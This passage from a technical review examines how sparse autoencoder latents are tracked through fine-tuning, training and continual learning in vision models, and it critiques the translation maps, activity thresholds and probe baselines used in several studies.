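The simplest real case, from Lim and colleagues, has only two stages. They trained their SAE, PatchSAE, on the next-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder, then applied the same SAE to CLIP before and after adaptation to a new classification task. The adaptation method, MaPLe, adds a few learned tokens to the inputs and early layers of both the image and text encoders and leaves all of CLIP's original weights unchanged.

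CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with an embedding of each class name. Adaptation could therefore raise accuracy by training the image encoder to detect new patterns that distinguish the classes, or by connecting patterns the model already detected to the right classes.

To find out which, Lim and colleagues counted how many image patches activated each latent in each class. They then sorted the most active latents into three groups: those whose counts stayed high after adaptation, those whose counts fell from high to low, and those whose counts rose from low to high. The table shows the average number of latents per class for four of the eleven datasets, including only the classes used in adaptation.

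| Dataset | High in both | Fell | Rose | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9 | 73.8 |
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3 | 88.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1 | 75.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6 | 73.1 |

On Flowers102, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the set of highly active latents barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from remapping existing concepts to classes. They give no percentage, and one can't be calculated from the latent counts, because a single new latent might account for much of a gain or none of it. They name EuroSAT as the exception, where about four latents per class became highly active, some of them specific to the class whose recognition had improved.

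They also tested the remapping directly, by keeping only the few latents that were most active for each class and removing the rest. With the same number of latents, the adapted model classified more accurately than the original, whichever model they had used to choose the latents. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because it shows that the adapted model classifies better even with the same latents. However, MaPLe's design makes some remapping likely, since its text tokens change the class embeddings, which can raise accuracy without altering any image latent.

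Using a frozen SAE was reasonable here because the image encoder's weights did not change. Lim and colleagues chose a prompt-based method for this reason and left full fine-tuning to future work.

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the image embeddings of the original CLIP, then applied it to versions whose weights had changed during fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives each version's similarity to the original, the share of variance the SAE left unexplained, and the share of the original latents the version preserved.

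| Model | CKA with original | Variance unexplained | Latents preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned weights averaged with the original's | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on embedding changes | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with an SAE-based penalty | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the unexplained share exceeds 1, which means the SAE reconstructs the embeddings less accurately than a constant guess would. Morelli and colleagues describe this model as having erased about 80% of its concepts, but that interpretation is doubtful because the SAE no longer describes the embeddings. Its latents could be silent because the patterns they tracked vanished, because those patterns moved, or because some vanished and others moved.

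The two models trained with a penalty are easier to interpret. The frozen SAE reconstructs their embeddings almost as well as the original model's, so changes in its latents are more likely to reflect changes in what the model encodes. In an example from Morelli and colleagues, the original CLIP classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner. A schooner latent was the most active, and a pirate-ship latent was second. Fine-tuning with the SAE-based penalty, which discourages the model from activating new latents or changing in ways the SAE can't represent, reversed the order of these two latents and corrected the classification.

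Sequential training, like ordinary fine-tuning, normally updates all the weights, which can shift the coordinates that a frozen SAE relies on. Studies that track latents this way can check for this drift by measuring how well the SAE reconstructs the later activations. A silent latent is fair evidence of a real change in that feature if reconstruction is still good, but if reconstruction has collapsed, the count of silent latents mostly measures how far the coordinates have drifted.

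### Firing patterns that settle before directions

The kind of move shown in the two-neuron example also occurs in real language models. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven points during the training of two Pythia models. They matched latents one to one between neighbouring checkpoints by the correlation of their activations on the same text, and rejected any match with a correlation below 0.5. In each model, they identified about 50 latents that stayed stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training.

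By step 1,000 of 143,000, these latents already fired on much the same text as they would at the end, but their decoder directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones and aligned with them only gradually. An SAE frozen at step 1,000 would probably have given wrong readings for many of these latents later in training.

The directions also affected the model's predictions. In the smaller model, replacing the final latents' directions with those from step 1,000 raised the prediction loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the latents (0.90 nats).

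The selection method explains part of the contrast between firing patterns and directions. Stecher and colleagues chose these latents because their firing patterns stayed similar, so the early stability of those patterns is unsurprising. They didn't select for changing directions, so the change in direction is more informative, although some of it must come from training each SAE separately. They predict that fine-tuning will also rotate directions while preserving what the latents respond to, but they haven't tested this, and their data come from ordinary pretraining.

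### Tracking latents through 300 epochs

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), the most detailed study of this kind in vision, combines a frozen SAE with matching to follow latents across the training time and layers of ViT-Tiny, a small 12-layer vision transformer. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues trained the model for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and separately on Mixed 10, a smaller dataset that groups ImageNet images into broad superclasses. The models reached accuracies of 72.6% and 86.4%, respectively.

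For each layer and sampled epoch, they trained a BatchTopK SAE with K = 32 and an expansion rate of 5 on the CLS token, a 192-dimensional vector that the transformer uses to summarise the whole image. Each SAE therefore had 960 latents. They then scored how well each latent at a reference epoch and layer (A) survived at every other epoch and layer (B).

The score uses Spearman's correlation, which compares how two sets of readings rank the images and so ignores changes in scale. Järve and colleagues compute it in two ways:

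- The frozen score applies the SAE from A to the activations at B and correlates the latent's new readings with its old ones.
- The matched score correlates the latent's readings at A with those of every latent in the SAE trained at B, and keeps the highest value.

The final score is the larger of the two, so either measure can make up for a failure of the other. Järve and colleagues reason that a low frozen score may mean that the feature has disappeared, but also that it has shifted, rotated or split. The matched score can handle a shift or rotation, but it fails if the SAE at B didn't happen to learn the feature.

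The cost is that errors now go mostly in one direction. The final score is never below either of its parts, so one accidentally high value is enough to make a lost feature look present. It also discards information that the separate scores would give:

| Frozen score | Matched score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The feature is still there, in the same direction |
| Low | High | The feature moved, or a related one took its place |
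| High | Low | The feature is still there, but the new SAE didn't learn it |
| Low | Low | The feature vanished, or it moved and the new SAE missed it |

The maximum is high in the first three rows and low only in the last.

Searching through up to 960 candidates inflates the score only a little by chance. If the latents at B were unrelated to the one at A, the best correlation would be about 0.015 on the 50,000 ImageNet-1k test images and about 0.06 on the 2,700 for Mixed 10, or somewhat higher for latents that rarely fire. The larger danger is that, among hundreds of latents, there will often be one that fires on many of the same images because it responds to a related pattern, like snow in the penguin example.

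The threshold for counting a feature as present is also relative. It is half of the latent's best score, excluding its comparison with itself. A latent whose best score elsewhere is 0.9 must score above 0.45 to count as present at a given epoch and layer, whereas one whose best score is 0.2 must score above only 0.1. This lets Järve and colleagues compare latents with very different score levels, but if a latent has no strong match anywhere, a weak resemblance can count as survival.

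To locate a feature at a given epoch, they average the layer numbers where it passes the threshold, giving layers with higher scores slightly more weight. For example, if layer 6 scores 0.9 and layer 8 scores 0.5, the feature's centre is at about 6.8. They call a feature migratory if its centre moves by more than one layer between the start and end of the period in which it is present. This category excludes spread features, which are detectable across many layers at once. Under their formula, similar scores in four layers are enough for a feature to count as spread.

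On ImageNet-1k, few features migrated towards deeper layers, at most 4% of the latents from any one reference epoch and layer. Migration towards earlier layers was more common. It occurred mainly in the first part of training and mostly involved features from early layers. Where it was strongest, features moved an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input. On Mixed 10, migration towards earlier layers was also concentrated in early training, but it mostly involved features from later layers.

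Deep layers stabilised first and most strongly. Early layers also became more stable during training, but never to the same degree. Some early-layer features nevertheless remained detectable for most of training, although their centres shifted, whereas features that deep and middle layers learned early on tended to disappear soon afterwards.

"Migration" here means that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect has changed. It doesn't show that the network now computes the feature in a different place, because each transformer layer adds its output to its input, and a pattern from an early layer can persist in many later ones. Taking the maximum over latents could also bias the location, because a layer whose SAE has more working latents has more candidates for a match.

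Järve and colleagues also examined what the latents responded to. They called a latent class-specific if its normalised activation for the top class was more than twice that for any other class.

| Reference epoch | Class-specific | All active latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 1,406 | 33% |

(The last two totals exceed the 960 latents of one SAE, so they must combine several SAEs.) Most of the increase in the share came by epoch 100. A latent's class specificity had no clear relation to how it migrated.

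Järve and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Spearman's correlation can be sensitive to ties, such as the many zeros in a sparse latent's activations. They trained each SAE for a fixed 150 epochs rather than until its loss stopped improving, and they didn't repeat the experiment with other random seeds. To check the matching, they followed one latent from epoch 1 and found that the top images of its later matches also showed tube-like objects, which is encouraging but covers only that latent.

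The study also covers one long training run on a fixed dataset, not a series of tasks. The model could revisit every image in every epoch, so no feature disappeared because its data was lost. In studies of sequential training, some latents will therefore change even when no new task arrives. A researcher who reads only one layer could think the network has lost a feature that has instead become easier to detect in another layer.

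Such background change may be small in a network that has finished learning its first task, since deep layers were stable late in the run. A control experiment could measure it by training one copy of the network on the second task and another on more of the first, for the same number of steps, and applying the same frozen SAE to both. Only the difference between the two copies could then be attributed to the new task.

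## Active, deleted and recovered latents

A frozen latent stops firing when its pattern vanishes, but also when the network moves the pattern to another direction. To tell these cases apart, Filus and colleagues apply the frozen SAE to the later network's activations twice, first unchanged and then after a linear map that converts them as closely as possible back into those of the earlier stage. If a latent fires only the second time, they conclude that the network still encodes the pattern in some form.

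### The procedure

Let h_t(x) be the network's activation for image x at the end of task t, and h_{t+s}(x) its activation for the same image after s further tasks. All the images come from task t, so any difference between the two activations comes from the network. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations h_t for the images of task t, then freeze it.
2. Fit a translation map T(h) = Ah + d, where the matrix A and the offset d minimise the average of ‖A h_{t+s}(x) + d − h_t(x)‖² over images of task t.
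3. Run the frozen SAE on three versions of each image's activation: the original h_t(x), the later h_{t+s}(x), and the translated T(h_{t+s}(x)).
4. Decide which latents are active in each version.
5. Compare the three sets of active latents.

Step 4 needs a rule for which latents count as active, because nearly every latent fires on at least a few images. Filus and colleagues compute each latent's mean activation over the training images of task t and count the latent as active if its activation exceeds this mean on at least 5% of those images. A sparse latent has a low mean, so most clear activations exceed it. For example, a latent with an activation of 2.0 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.2.

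A latent is seemingly deleted if it is active in the original version but not in the later one. It is recovered if it is also active in the translated version. Two ratios summarise the counts:

deletion ratio = seemingly deleted latents / latents active at stage t

regained count ratio = recovered latents / seemingly deleted latents

Suppose 100 latents are active after the first task, 40 of them are inactive after the second, and translation reactivates 30 of those 40. The deletion ratio is 40%, the regained count ratio is 75%, and the other 10 latents remain inactive.

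A third measure, the regained activation mass, uses the strength of the activations instead of a yes-or-no count. Write a_t for a latent's average activation at stage t, a_{t+s} for its average when read directly at the later stage, and ã for its average after translation. The regained share is

(ã − a_{t+s}) / (a_t − a_{t+s}).

If a latent averages 2.0 at stage t, 0.2 later and 1.5 after translation, it lost 1.8 and regained 1.3, or 72%.

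The count and the mass can give different results. For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 2.0 on 6% of the images at stage t, doesn't activate on any images later, and has an activation of 2.0 on 4.8% of the images after translation. It has regained 80% of its mass, but it doesn't count as recovered because 4.8% is just below the 5% threshold.

### Linear maps between stages

Researchers had already used linear maps between stages to reduce forgetting. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (Gu, Shim and Shkurti, 2023) added the term ‖A h(x) − h′(x)‖ to the training loss, where h′ is a frozen copy of the network from the end of the previous task and A is a matrix learned alongside the new network. The new network can rotate, reflect or rescale its features as long as some matrix maps them back to the old ones.

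Their reasoning also explains what it means to recover a latent. Suppose a direction w separated two old classes, so that w·h′(x) was above some threshold for one class and below it for the other. If the translation map A is exact, so that A h(x) = h′(x), then w·h′(x) = (Aᵀw)·h(x), and the direction Aᵀw separates the same classes in the new network. Similarly, a latent fires when the activation is large enough along its encoder direction e. With an exact map, the new network still contains the latent's signal along Aᵀe, but the frozen SAE reads along e. Real maps are approximate, so the recovered signal contains errors.

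Gu and colleagues tested their loss term on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks of two classes, using the harder class-incremental evaluation and a buffer of 200 images. DER++ reached an average accuracy of 72.2% with the linear map and 65.4% without it. Forcing the new features to equal the old ones gave 68.4%, so allowing linear change helped. Replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network gave 72.0%, which was no better. But the loss term pushed these networks towards linear change, so the result doesn't show that ordinary sequential training changes features linearly.

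How researchers fit a map affects what they can conclude from its success. Much of the evidence on this comes from model stitching, in which a small trained map connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares two ways to fit the map. Task loss matching trains it to make the combined network classify correctly. Direct matching minimises the distance between the mapped activations and the second network's own activations for the same images, without using labels.

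As a basic check, Balogh and Jelasity tested whether each method rates a layer as most similar to itself. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, direct matching did so every time, but task loss matching only 64% of the time. They also found that task loss matching can send the receiving layers activations that are unlike any they normally get but still lead to the right class.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give a more extreme example in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They stitched a network trained on plain coloured images into one trained to recognise grey digits. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although none of the coloured images contained a digit.

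Filus and colleagues use direct matching, which requires their map to reproduce each image's old activation. This avoids the main fault of task loss matching, where a map can succeed just by producing the right class.

The map requires the old network's activations for old images, which a researcher can get by keeping those images and a copy of the old network. A sequentially trained model has neither, and its classifier receives the later activations without the map applied. A recovered latent can therefore belong to a class that the model now misclassifies.

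### Results for the four training strategies

Filus and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on three task sequences, using the four strategies described earlier (SGD, EWC, LwF and DER++). In the table, all tasks within a split are assumed to have the same number of classes.

| Dataset | Tasks | Classes per task | One class's share of a task's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 5 | 20% |
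| Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 100 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 20 | 5% |

A separate SAE was trained for each task. ResNet-18 normally has 512 features before its classifier, so the expansion rate of 2 would give each SAE 1,024 latents.

When the later activations were read directly, deletion was highest for SGD and EWC, which also lost the most accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task. Translation reduced the deletion ratio to nearly zero for LwF but reduced it less for DER++.

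The difference between LwF and DER++ may come from which outputs each one constrains. LwF constrains the old-class outputs on every new training image, which limits how the last layer can change across many inputs. DER++ constrains outputs only on the images in its buffer, and training on their labels can preserve accuracy even if the features change in complicated ways. Filus and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

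In the ten-task sequence, deletion increased as the network learned more tasks. The regained count ratio was highest for LwF and EWC, and about the same for SGD and DER++. For every strategy except LwF, this ratio fell slightly as more tasks followed.

The strategies ranked differently on accuracy. Across the ten tasks, DER++ had the best overall accuracy and LwF had lower but more even accuracy, while SGD's accuracy on old tasks fell sharply. Filus and colleagues conclude that DER++ mainly preserves a network's outputs, while LwF and EWC better preserve its internal organisation.

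The regained count ratio is weak evidence for that conclusion because its denominator, the number of latents lost, differs between strategies. Suppose EWC and DER++ both start with 100 active latents. EWC loses 40 and recovers 32, or 80%, while DER++ loses 10 and recovers 5, or 50%. EWC has the higher ratio, but 8 of its latents are still missing, compared with 5 for DER++. The deletion ratio after translation is a fairer comparison because it divides the number of missing latents by the number active at the start.

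On CIFAR-10, EWC also started from a much less accurate network than the other strategies. That network may rely on simpler patterns, like colour, that a later network would probably also encode. EWC's high recovery could therefore come partly from its starting network. A fair test would start all four strategies from the same network trained on the first task.

These ratios probably also depend on the layer. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) compared linear probes for the first of 50 tasks before and after a network learned the other 49. Across nine layers, the loss in probe accuracy increased roughly linearly with the size of the layer's activations, which increased with depth. Deletion measured near a network's output may therefore overstate how much its earlier layers changed.

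On CIFAR-10 with DER++, the number of active latents rose after the second task. The deletion ratio does not capture this rise because it only tracks latents that were active at the start. The number can rise because a BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed threshold after training. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) defines this threshold as the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation that survives the batch-wide selection.

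With a fixed threshold, the number of active latents can change from one stage to the next. In one of the language models that Bussmann and colleagues tested, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. If a network's activations grow during the second task, more latents can pass the threshold even if the network has learned no new patterns. If the activations shrink, many latents can fall below the threshold at once. The rise under DER++ therefore doesn't show that the network encoded more patterns from the first task.

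### Would a nonlinear map recover more?

Filus and colleagues also replaced the linear map with a small three-layer neural network. The network did slightly worse for most combinations of dataset and strategy. It recovered more latents in only two cases, DER++ on CIFAR-10 and SGD on two-task Tiny ImageNet, where the gain was one to three latents. They conclude that the recoverable part of the change is largely linear.

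The nonlinear map usually did worse than the linear one, which limits what this comparison can prove. A three-layer network can closely imitate a linear map, so with ideal training and enough data it should have done at least as well. This suggests that the network overfitted or was not trained well enough, and a better-trained one might recover more. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that more expressive maps could also recover more. Their experiment shows that a modest nonlinear map does not easily improve on a linear one, which matches what Gu and colleagues found when they used such maps in training.

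### How stable the counts are

Filus and colleagues repeated one configuration, LwF on two-task Tiny ImageNet, ten times. Most measures varied little between runs, but the regained count ratio varied more. They also varied K, the SAE batch size and the activity threshold in this configuration, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

However, translation works best for LwF. Few latents disappear under LwF and most of those return, so changing a setting can't alter the conclusion much. SGD would have been a harder test because more latents stay missing after translation.

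Each latent's top nine images from before and after the second task usually shared a theme, and some of the same images often appeared in both sets. The later set for the bison latent (687), which translation recovered, also included a girl in a sombrero.

Filus and colleagues chose all the later images using translated activations, even for latents that had stayed active without translation. The translation map is meant to reproduce the old activations, so some agreement is expected. The images support the claim that translation brings patterns back, but they don't show what a retained latent responds to without translation.

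### Which latents the 5% rule includes

The 5% rule limits which patterns the method can track. If an SAE has 1,024 latents and activates 10 per image on average, the average latent fires on only about 1% of images. At most 10 / 0.05 = 200 latents can fire on at least 5% of images, so the rule selects no more than the most frequently active fifth of the dictionary.

This calculation assumes that K is an average per image, as Bussmann and colleagues define it. Filus and colleagues don't say which definition they use, and the Kempner Institute's documentation for the library they used describes the setting as a total for the whole batch. Under that definition, a batch of 16 images would keep 10 activations instead of 160, and at most 12 latents could reach 5%.

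The tests with other batch sizes make it more likely that the 10 active latents are counted per image. If they were counted across a batch of 256 images, an image would activate only about 0.04 latents on average, and no latent could be active on 5% of images. Yet Filus and colleagues report similar results for batch sizes from 16 to 256.

The rule also treats the three task sequences differently. In CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 20% of a task's images, a latent for red cars counts as active if it fires on a quarter of the cars. In the ten-task Tiny ImageNet sequence, each class makes up 5% of a task's images, so a latent that fires only on part of one class can never count as active. In the two-task version, a latent must fire on as many images as five whole classes contain. The reported recovery of fine-grained information on Tiny ImageNet should therefore apply mainly to patterns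 shared by several classes, such as fur or grass.

Some of the published examples are hard to reconcile with the rule. Filus and colleagues count latent 687 as active after the first task, although it fired on only 76 images. Tiny ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so the first of two tasks should have 5,000. The latent would have fired on 1.5% of them, well below 5%. Filus and colleagues may have applied the rule to fewer images, or differently from how they describe.

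The penguin latent, 370, raises a similar question. King penguins are one of 100 classes and make up 1% of the task's images. To count as active on the full set, the latent would have to fire on at least four other images for every king penguin. Either it is much less specific than its top nine images suggest, or the rule for counting a latent as active again differs from its description.

Filus and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.6% to 20% and found that higher thresholds left fewer active latents but did not change the overall pattern. They chose 5% partly because removing the inactive latents reduced accuracy only slightly. That is a sensible way to select latents that matter for classification, but it tends to exclude rare patterns, which could be easier to forget because fewer training images contain them.

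A fixed cut-off can also class a latent as deleted after a small drop in frequency but as retained after a much larger one. A latent that falls from 5.2% of images to 4.8% counts as deleted, while one that falls from 40% to 6% counts as retained. Reporting each latent's frequency at both stages would avoid this.

A more serious problem is that the rule counts how many images activate a latent without checking whether they are the same images. The latent that switched from penguins to trucks in the two-neuron example would therefore count as retained. A recovered latent can likewise fire on different images than it did originally. Latent 687 fired on 76 images at the first stage and on 77 after translation, but these totals don't show how many images the two sets share. Comparing the sets would fix this. For example, a researcher could require a retained latent to fire again on at least half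 of its original images, and limit how many new images it may fire on.

### Recovery without memory

A translation map can also use a related pattern to reactivate a latent whose own pattern the network has lost. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 images show penguins and 25 show snow, including all 20 with penguins. The network has stopped encoding penguins but still encodes snow. Before the second task, the first neuron's activation h₁ was 1 for images with penguins and 0 for the others, and the latent computed ReLU(h₁ − 0.5).

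The best linear map predicts the old activation from snow. Since 20 of the 25 snowy images show penguins, it assigns 0.8 to every snowy image and 0 to the rest. The latent now activates at 0.3 on those 25 images. Its mean at the first stage was 0.1, so it easily passes the activity rule and counts as recovered. Its total activation is now 25 × 0.3 = 7.5, which is 75% of the original 20 × 0.5 = 10.

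If 50 images had shown snow instead, the map would have assigned each of them 0.4. This is below the latent's cut-off of 0.5, so the latent would not have activated. In both cases the network has lost the penguin pattern completely, and whether the latent counts as recovered depends only on how well snow predicts penguins.

Least squares fitting can also hide patterns that survive, because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. A noisy but real penguin signal may be too weak in the prediction to activate the latent. Failure to recover a latent therefore does not prove that its pattern is gone.

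Class information could produce many recoveries of the first kind. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues replaced a network's activations with random noise that formed ten clusters, one for each digit class, and could stitch this noise into a digit classifier without losing accuracy. They trained their map on the classification task, but direct matching should also be able to use such clusters. It could send the centre of each cluster to the average old activation for that class, and any latent that responds to a whole class would then fire again.

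A later network can provide such clusters without retaining what it learned from the first task. Birds and trucks differ in colour, outline and background, so a network trained only on cats and ships would probably separate them fairly well. The map could use that separation to reactivate a bird latent. Recovery is more informative for latents that distinguish images within a class, such as a latent that separates birds in flight from birds on the ground, because the class averages cannot reproduce those differences.

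To measure how much recovery reflects memory, researchers need a comparison network that never trained on task t. They could train it on the same sequence without that task, fit a separate translation map from its activations to h_t, and apply the same frozen SAE. Filus and colleagues report no such control. If the comparison network recovered 70% of the deleted latents and the later network that did train on task t recovered 75%, at most the 5-point difference could be attributed to memory of that task.

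In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to run this control for class accuracy. They split MiniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, into 20 tasks of five classes and trained a network on 19 of them in turn by plain fine-tuning. For each of the first nine tasks, they also trained a network on the same sequence without that task. They then fitted a new linear probe to each network and compared the probes' accuracy on the omitted task.

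Right after training on a task, the network had 12 to 23 percentage points higher probe accuracy on it than a network that had never seen the task. By the end of the sequence, this lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. Probes could still classify old tasks well above chance, but almost all of the information they used was also present in the network that had never seen those tasks. Hess and colleagues note that the measurement errors were too large to show whether a small real difference remained.

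Many latents recovered under SGD, especially after several further tasks, would therefore likely also be recoverable from a network never trained on task t. This is uncertain because class accuracy is a coarser measure than the activity of individual latents. The result may also transfer poorly to two-task CIFAR-10, where the comparison network would learn only five classes and might develop too few general features to reconstruct the old activations.

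An untrained network would provide a lower baseline. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the map itself learns. For latents, this would show how many can be recovered from only the pixel information that random weights pass on. The comparison network trained on the other tasks would then show how many more can be recovered because of general visual training.

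Hess and colleagues also applied their control to LwF, for the sixth task. The network that had trained on the task continued to outperform the one that hadn't, so LwF preserved at least some information specific to that task. LwF also has the highest recovery in Filus and colleagues' experiments, and its recovered latents are the most likely to reflect memory of the old task.

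## Decodable and lost latents

Some seemingly deleted latents stay inactive even after translation. Filus and colleagues test whether the later activations still predict which images used to activate each of these latents. A latent counts as decodable if the prediction succeeds to any degree, and as lost otherwise.

### One probe per latent

For each latent, Filus and colleagues label an image "on" if the latent's activation was above zero at stage t, and "off" otherwise. They then train a logistic regression (a linear probe) to predict this label from the later activation h_{t+s}(x), and score it on test images. The cut-off of zero is lower than the one in the activity rule, which uses the latent's mean activation, so more images count as "on" and the two groups are closer in size.

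Filus and colleagues also use balanced class weights, which make the "on" and "off" groups count equally in the loss, so that a probe can't do well by almost always predicting "off". If a latent is on for 50 of 1,000 images, each "on" image counts 19 times as much as each "off" image.

Recovery uses a single translation map for the whole activation space, followed by the latent's original encoder weights, whereas a probe has a separate direction and threshold for each latent. If an exact map restores a latent, a probe can also predict it, because the map and the encoder weights form a linear function that the probe could learn. But a probe may also predict a latent that the map fails to restore, because the probe can pick up a weak signal that the map obscures.

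The extra flexibility also makes false positives more likely. In the earlier example, the network still encodes snow but no longer encodes penguins. If 50 of the 100 images show snow, translation does not reactivate the penguin latent, but a class-balanced probe would predict "on" for every snowy image. It would be right about all 20 penguin images and wrong about the other 30. Its balanced accuracy would be 81% and its F1 0.57, so the latent would count as decodable even though the network no longer encodes penguins.

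### Which latents stayed decodable

In the two-task experiments, LwF and EWC kept higher average balanced accuracy and F1 than SGD and DER++, and their scores varied less across latents. Under every strategy, some latents remained easy to predict while others became much harder to predict. Over ten tasks, both scores fell steadily for SGD and DER++ and stayed almost flat for LwF. The labels come from stage t and never change, so the fall must come from the later activations. No latent met the definition of lost.

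Filus and colleagues give scores for five individual latents:

| Latent | Dataset | Strategy | Recovered by translation | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | Tiny ImageNet | LwF | Yes | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 358 | Tiny ImageNet | DER++ | Yes | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 146 | Tiny ImageNet | LwF | Yes | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 14 | CIFAR-10 | SGD | No | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 677 | CIFAR-10 | SGD | No | 0.75 | 0.28 |

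The two scores together limit how precise each probe can be. For latent 14, whose top images show birds, about seven in ten of the probe's positive predictions must be false positives. For latent 677, which mixes cats and cars, more than four in five must be.

The bison latent, 687, fired on 76 test images. The two-task Tiny ImageNet sequence uses only the first 40 classes, 20 per task, so the first task has 1,000 test images. The latent therefore fired on 7.6% of them, which is consistent with the 5% activity rule. Each class makes up 5% of the task's images, so a king penguin latent can pass the rule without firing on much else. The probe for latent 687 must have correctly flagged about 74 of the 76 images and wrongly flagged about 36 others.

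The comparison between strategies has the same weakness as the regained count ratio, because each average covers only the latents that became inactive under that strategy. A strategy that moves many latents can therefore score higher without preserving more. Scoring every latent that was active at stage t would remove this bias.

### Why no latent counted as lost

Filus and colleagues define a lost latent as one that translation doesn't recover and whose probe has an F1 of exactly 0. F1 is 0 only if the probe identifies none of the "on" images, and random guessing almost never scores that low.

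Take a latent that is on for 5% of images, and a predictor that tosses a coin for each image. It finds half of the "on" images, so its recall is 0.5. Only 5% of its "on" answers are correct, so its precision is 0.05. Its F1 is

2 × 0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09.

With 50 "on" images in the test set, guessing by coin flip has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of missing all of them, so a latent with no readable trace in the later activations would still count as decodable.

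The F1 that guessing achieves also rises with the latent's frequency:

| Share of images where the latent is on | F1 of a coin toss | F1 of always answering "on" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Latent 677 can be decoded better than chance, since its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and guessing gives 0.50 however often a latent is on. Its F1 of 0.28 would not be enough to show this, because guessing can score about as well for a latent that is on for a fifth of the images. The two latents in the table above that translation failed to recover are therefore decodable by this stricter standard too. But Filus and colleagues report no chance level for the other latents, so finding no lost latents is not evidence that a trace of every latent survived.

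The balanced class weights make the definition even harder to meet. Without them, a probe that finds no signal would usually predict "off" for every image, which gives an F1 of 0. A probe that finds a weak signal could do the same. For example, if the later activations raise the probability that a latent was on from 5% to 30% for some images, an unweighted probe would still predict "off" for all of them. Whether a latent counts as lost can therefore depend on the probe's class weights.

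Filus and colleagues chose zero as the boundary because it is a clear case that requires no adjustable threshold. They acknowledge that the boundary is "not absolute" and that a latent with a very low F1 may be only marginally recoverable, and so may be lost for practical purposes. These caveats are fair, but they don't address the chance level.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied a similar problem in language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They asked whether an accurate probe shows that a network encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task on its own. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the vectors that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the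 same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. This result supports Filus and colleagues' choice of linear probes, but it doesn't provide a baseline for their probes.

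In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need baselines but reject the control task. The best strategy on that task is pure memorisation, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that memorise badly, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation. They would use the most accurate probe available and change the input instead of the labels. Their baseline probe receives a reduced version of the representation, such as the word's identity without its context. The difference in information between the full and reduced versions, which they call the gain, measures what the context adds.

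The two approaches may differ less in practice than in principle. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and gain have very similar approximation errors if both use the same loss, and concludes that the two measures should favour similar probes.

A control task can also fail if the representation encodes the control labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked like the least selective of those tested because it scored well on random labels assigned to each word, but the paper's other experiments showed the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a representation carries no information about random labels. Assigning a random label to each image class would have the same weakness, because a vision model's activations usually encode the class.

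### A criterion that allows for chance

Hewitt and Liang's control doesn't carry over directly to images, because images don't repeat as words do. The nearest equivalent of word identity is the image's class, which can explain much of a probe's success.

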